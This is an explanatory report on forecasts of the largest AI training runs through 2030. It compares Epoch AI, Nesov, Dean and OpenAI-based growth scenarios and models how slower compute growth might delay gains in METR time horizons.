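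Existing sites could also support much larger runs. If Colossus 2 spent 8.6 months training one model at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, ten times the estimate for Astra. By late 2028, Hyperion could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly what a run would need if training compute grew 5× a year from Astra. Such a run would take the whole site for most of a year, but owners often divide their largest sites among several users. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI developer.

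## How do current forecasts differ, and why?

If the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, current forecasts for the largest run at the end of 2030 range from about 4 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^29 FLOP, a factor of about 160. Forecasters mostly agree about chips, and expect a dollar to buy 1.2 to 1.4 times as much computation each year. They disagree about how long budgets will keep rising and what share of its computing power a developer will put into one run.

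### Epoch AI expects the trend to continue

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in compute by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Epoch estimated what supply bottlenecks would allow but did not analyse in depth whether developers would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

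A year later Epoch AI made an actual forecast in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. The report predicts that training compute will keep growing 4× to 5× a year and reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch argued that this growth had lasted since 2010, that companies were already planning clusters for 2028, and that AI developers' revenue was growing fast enough to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A single run also used only about 2.5% of the world's AI chips, so runs could grow faster than the total stock of chips for some time.

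Epoch's figure of 10^29 FLOP for 2030 is easier to reach than the growth rate suggests. Epoch described it as 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models, which implies a starting point of 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 had already used five times that. Compute would have to grow 4.6× a year to get from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 to 10^29 by the start of 2030, but only 3.2× a year to get there by the end of 2030.

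Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a better idea of the uncertainty, with three scenarios that differ in the cost of the largest cluster. The FLOP figures below are rough conversions of these costs, assuming that hardware costs $22,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s in 2026, that its price-performance improves 1.4× a year, and that it runs at 40% utilisation for 180 days.

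| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Approximate size of run | First model above 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 10^30 FLOP | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building, then stop increasing investment because AI progress disappoints. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. Epoch first set the median at $300 billion and the aggressive figure at $2 trillion, but lowered both because the runs would have needed too much electricity. Training in the aggressive scenario would still need about 700 gigawatts, seven times the power Epoch expected all AI data centres to have in 2030.

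Epoch's estimates of investment spanned a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and run length. Even the conservative scenario assumes a large increase over known runs. At the hardware price used in the table, the 100,000 or so chips that trained GPT-6 Astra cost about $5.5 billion, less than a fifth of a $30 billion cluster.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown around 2029

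Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what would happen if budgets stopped rising. He compared the hardware available for the largest runs every two years:

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10^18 | — |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | — | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
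| 2030 (projected) | — | — | $770 billion |

Speed rose about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55× a year. From 2024 to 2026, cost rose 2.35× a year and price-performance about 1.4×. Nesov thought a $140 billion system was just about plausible in 2028, but thought developers could not pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable by then.

Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance. Growth therefore falls from 3.55× a year to 1.4×:

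increase from 2022 to 2028 = 3.55^6 ≈ 2,000

years to repeat it = log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6

The second 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050 in Nesov's scenario, which assumes that AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. He did not particularly expect this scenario but thought he could not rule it out.

#### Why larger runs might disappoint

One of Nesov's reasons was a shortage of text. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They get more out of each FLOP but need more data. Nesov estimated that a model using one parameter in 32 at a time might train best on 240 tokens per active parameter. If training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP at that ratio would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion would have to repeat them 14 times, and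 experiments suggest that repetition starts to lose value after about five times.

Nesov also suspected that reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities a model already had. In that case, more reinforcement learning alone could not make up for the missing text.

Epoch AI agreed that public human-written text could run out before 2030, but expected images, video and AI-generated data to make up the shortfall. OpenAI was already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year.

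So far, the evidence supports Epoch's view that AI would keep improving. Models advanced quickly in 2026, and revenue at the leading developers grew greatly. But the largest known training run only doubled in size between Grok 4 and Astra. If developers can improve models this quickly without much larger runs, they have less reason to pay for them.

#### The replies from Dean and Greenblatt

Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027, replied that 1.4× was too low because factories would keep increasing their chip output. Dean guessed that the chip area produced would grow 1.3× a year and performance per unit of area 1.2× a year, which together give 1.56× a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

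Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected unusually large gains in FLOP per dollar before 2030 because competition would remove most of Nvidia's profit margin, which could make a data centre 30% to 60% cheaper. Greenblatt also expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028. He thought AI progress would not obviously slow until two or three years after compute growth did, because developers need time to learn to use new hardware and algorithms would keep improving for a while.

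Nesov answered that lower margins would help only once. Even if 90% of the price of an H100 server were profit, removing that profit would cut the cost of a whole cluster by about 62%, equal to 2.8 years of progress at 1.4× a year. A price cut before 2029 would add to the fast growth of the 2020s and make the later slowdown look sharper. He also doubted that total chip output mattered much to a single company limited by money.

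But Nesov accepted that budgets would probably grow a little. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost about $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, while the largest technology companies could spend around $80 billion a year 25 years later. By analogy, he guessed that a training system in 2050 might cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure. That would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. The sixfold rise implies budget growth of around 1.1× a year. Combined with price-performance gains, this gives compute growth of about 1.54× a year, almost the same as Dean's 1.56×. The 1.1× is only a long-run average, since Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery.

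Another commenter asked why chips would keep improving if spending stopped growing, since chip sales pay for research. Nesov replied that 1.4× was only an anchor, and that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance improved more slowly too, as it would under Wright's law.

#### What changed in 2026

Nesov based his 2026 figure on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which he thought could train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI probably used only about a quarter of that compute to train Astra. The site was growing roughly as he expected, but OpenAI said it trained Astra on a little over 100,000 chips, not 400,000.

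Nesov's own estimates from earlier in 2026 show growth slowing much less sharply. They put the largest run at 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, 10^29 in 2030 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. Growth from 2028 to 2031 would average 2.2× a year, partly because he assumed that a leading company's data centres would expand from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 40 at the end of 2030. The figures are also higher because they are for 8-bit arithmetic. By his numbers, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, compared with twice as many for earlier chips. He made the estimates before Anthropic's disclosure led him to lower his figures for its models.

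### Dean's supply forecast, checked against 2026

Dean based an April 2025 forecast on manufacturing capacity. Dean expected that high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor would limit the output of AI chips through 2027. Suppliers planned to expand both by about 1.6× a year. Dean thought they would manage 2×, but lowered this to 1.65× because the products were getting harder to make.

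The factories that make the processors had more spare capacity. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of capacity on the two most advanced types of production line at TSMC, the main manufacturer, and they would need no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, Dean expected processor production to become the limit and growth in chip output to fall to about 1.25× a year.

The table compares the forecast with later estimates. Dean used OpenAI as the example of a leading company. The estimate for the end of 2026 starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents running a year earlier and applies the latest growth rate of 2.6×.

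| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 42 million running |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| AI data centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | close to $1 trillion |
| OpenAI's compute bill, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
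| Largest run completed by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Dean forecast the number of chips very well. Spending was higher than expected, partly because memory and other components became more expensive, but the expected and actual spending totals may not cover exactly the same things.

Dean's forecast for training runs was about eight times too high. He assumed that the leading company would put 40% of its compute into a run lasting seven or eight months. With 9% of a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, the company would have used about 650,000 for the run. Even Astra, which came later, used only about 250,000, for perhaps three or four months. Developers keep most of their chips for experiments and customers. Epoch AI found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took only a minority of research and development compute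 at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A forecast of the largest run can therefore be wrong even when the forecast of chip supply is good.

### Forecasting from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used OpenAI's own spending projections through 2030. They converted dollars to FLOP by assuming that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In their forecast, OpenAI's compute grows roughly on trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. For years after 2030, they extended the 2029–2030 growth rate.

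A company knows more than outsiders about its contracts and expected revenue, but its plans change quickly. The projection dates from September 2025, and OpenAI has since raised its planned spending. The new plans imply that spending will grow about 1.45× to 1.65× a year from 2026 to 2030. If price-performance improves 1.4× a year, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.0× to 2.3× a year.

OpenAI may also stop being the company with the most compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

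### From 10^27 FLOP to 2030

Every forecast in the table starts from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. The rates from Dean and OpenAI are for a company's or the industry's total compute, so applying them to the largest training run assumes that its share of that compute and its duration stay constant.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Increase in four years | Largest run, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
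| Trend since 2020 continues | 5× | 625× | 6 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Epoch AI's median scenario | 4.6× | 450× | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Run grows as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 39× | 4 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Run grows as fast as OpenAI's planned compute | 2.0× to 2.3× | 16–28× | 2–3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Nesov's 2025 scenario | 3.55× to 2028, then 1.4× | 25× | 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Dean's rates | 3.4× in 2027, then 1.56× | 13× | 10^28 FLOP |
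| Budgets stop growing now | 1.4× | 4× | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |

If Astra's compute is twice or half the estimate, every result changes by a factor of two. The choice of growth rate affects the results much more.

Growth in spending explains the gap between 1.4× and 2.5× a year, which compounds to tenfold over four years. When chip sales grow 2.5× a year, spending on chips grows about 1.79× a year, which is also tenfold over four years.

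The further 16-fold gap between growth of 2.5× and 5× a year comes from how developers use the chips. If chip supply grows 2.5× a year, training runs can grow 5× a year only by using a larger share of the chips or lasting longer. If runs lengthened to the 8.6-month limit, their share would only have to rise from about 1%, as with Astra, to 6% or 7%.

But chip supply probably can't grow 2.5× a year until 2030, because annual spending would have to reach about $10 trillion. If spending reaches about $3.2 trillion in 2030, as in the earlier central assumption, the hardware in use will be worth four to five times as much as in 2026, and each dollar of it will provide 3.8 times as much computing power. The world's total computing power would therefore grow 15- to 19-fold, or about 2× a year.

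On that path, a run could still grow 2.5× a year if its share of the world's AI compute rose from 1% to between 2% and 3%. Growth of 5× a year would require 11% to 19% of that compute for 8.6 months. OpenAI's share for all its work was about the same at the end of 2025, at 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Developers could therefore achieve the growth in the 2.5× row without unusual choices, but 5× would require either much faster growth in spending or devoting an extraordinary share of the world's chips to one run.

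### How compute growth might affect AI capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues studied how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities, using a measure called the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to complete the software tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

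#### The model

The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* and on an algorithmic multiplier *A*, which measures how much developers get out of each FLOP:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If algorithms improve too fast for the available experiments, *A*^*β* outgrows *E*^*λ* and progress slows down. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. With steady growth in *E*, the two settle at the same pace:

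growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

All growth rates here are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research and development compute, so *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. This gives:

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

The elasticity *ε* is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. The time horizon and OpenAI's compute had both grown at roughly constant rates, so the equation implies that *ε* was constant. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

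The result assumes that only a lack of compute holds back algorithmic research. It therefore excludes a software-only feedback loop, in which AI researchers improve AI quickly without more chips. Accounting for human researchers changes the result little. If compute growth halved while hiring continued as before, growth in the horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

#### A small test

If *ε* is constant, models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

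Once differences between model families and benchmarks were accounted for, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation. Correcting for models trained with a suboptimal balance of size and data raised this to 95%. The estimated elasticity was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms did not change.

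The test only modestly supports the model. It covers two families, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Other theories also predict a straight line.

#### The predicted delays

On the old trend, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability by 2029. With OpenAI's projected slowdown, it would do so by 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after compute slows:

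delay = time left on the old trend when growth slows × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

If the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives a year late, while one due in 2032 arrives four years late. Delays also lengthen if each increase in compute helps less than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this in their test, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

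#### Newer data from METR

Progress has since been much faster than the model would predict. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were therefore growing about 10× a year, compared with 3.3× for a seven-month doubling. Whitfill and colleagues had found that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025. Under their model, OpenAI's compute would now also have to grow roughly 10× a year, but it has recently grown about 4× a year.

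Something else must therefore have sped up progress. Reinforcement learning may have made each FLOP more useful, and AI systems now do some of the research. METR also introduced new, harder tasks, which could affect the measured rate.

The faster pace makes the predicted delay for one-month tasks look doubtful. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If a month of work is 167 hours, reaching it would take another 2.6 doublings, or nine to ten months at the current rate. That would be in the second half of 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth slows.

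Slower compute growth could still slow the increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, known as the time horizon. If the horizon grows 10× in a year when compute grows 4×, it scales as compute to the power of about 1.7. If that relationship held, slowing compute growth to 2× a year would reduce horizon growth to about 3.2× a year, close to the earlier rate of doubling every seven months. This calculation is based on a short period of unusually fast progress, and it would fail if AI researchers could keep improving algorithms without more chips.

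### Laws, pauses and AI-designed chips

None of these forecasts estimates the effect of a law or a deliberate decision to slow down. Epoch AI lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth could depart from its trend, but it assumes in its projections that neither happens.

The effect of a restriction would depend on what governments or developers restricted. A fixed cap on training compute would hold the largest run at that level regardless of budgets. If the largest runs stopped growing for a year and then grew at their old rate again, the 2030 figure would be five times lower in the top row of the table and 1.4 times lower in the bottom row. But developers could catch up quickly if chip deliveries continued during the pause, because they would have more hardware when it ended. Restricting chip production or data centre construction would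 have a more lasting effect.

AI could also speed up growth by improving chips. Dean expected only a small effect, because companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere and further gains in chip efficiency were getting harder to achieve. Allowing for it raised the forecast for the average AI chip of 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the computation per unit of area of an H100. Faster design would also add little to total supply before 2030 unless AI shortened construction, since a new factory takes about three years to build.

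AI might have a larger effect by making investment more profitable. Epoch cites an economic model in which a large enough training run could automate all work. In that model, the best level of AI investment quickly rises above 10% of world output. That would be more than $11 trillion a year, enough to pay for chip sales that grow 2.5× annually until 2030.

Very large runs may also use their hardware less efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, moving data within and between chips starts to limit training above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and communication delays would block runs above 2 × 10^31. Developers might avoid this by processing far more data in each training step. If the largest run grew 5× a year from 10^27 FLOP, it would pass the lower limit in late 2028. Unless developers solved the problem by then, utilisation would fall and each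 dollar would buy less training compute than the forecasts assume.
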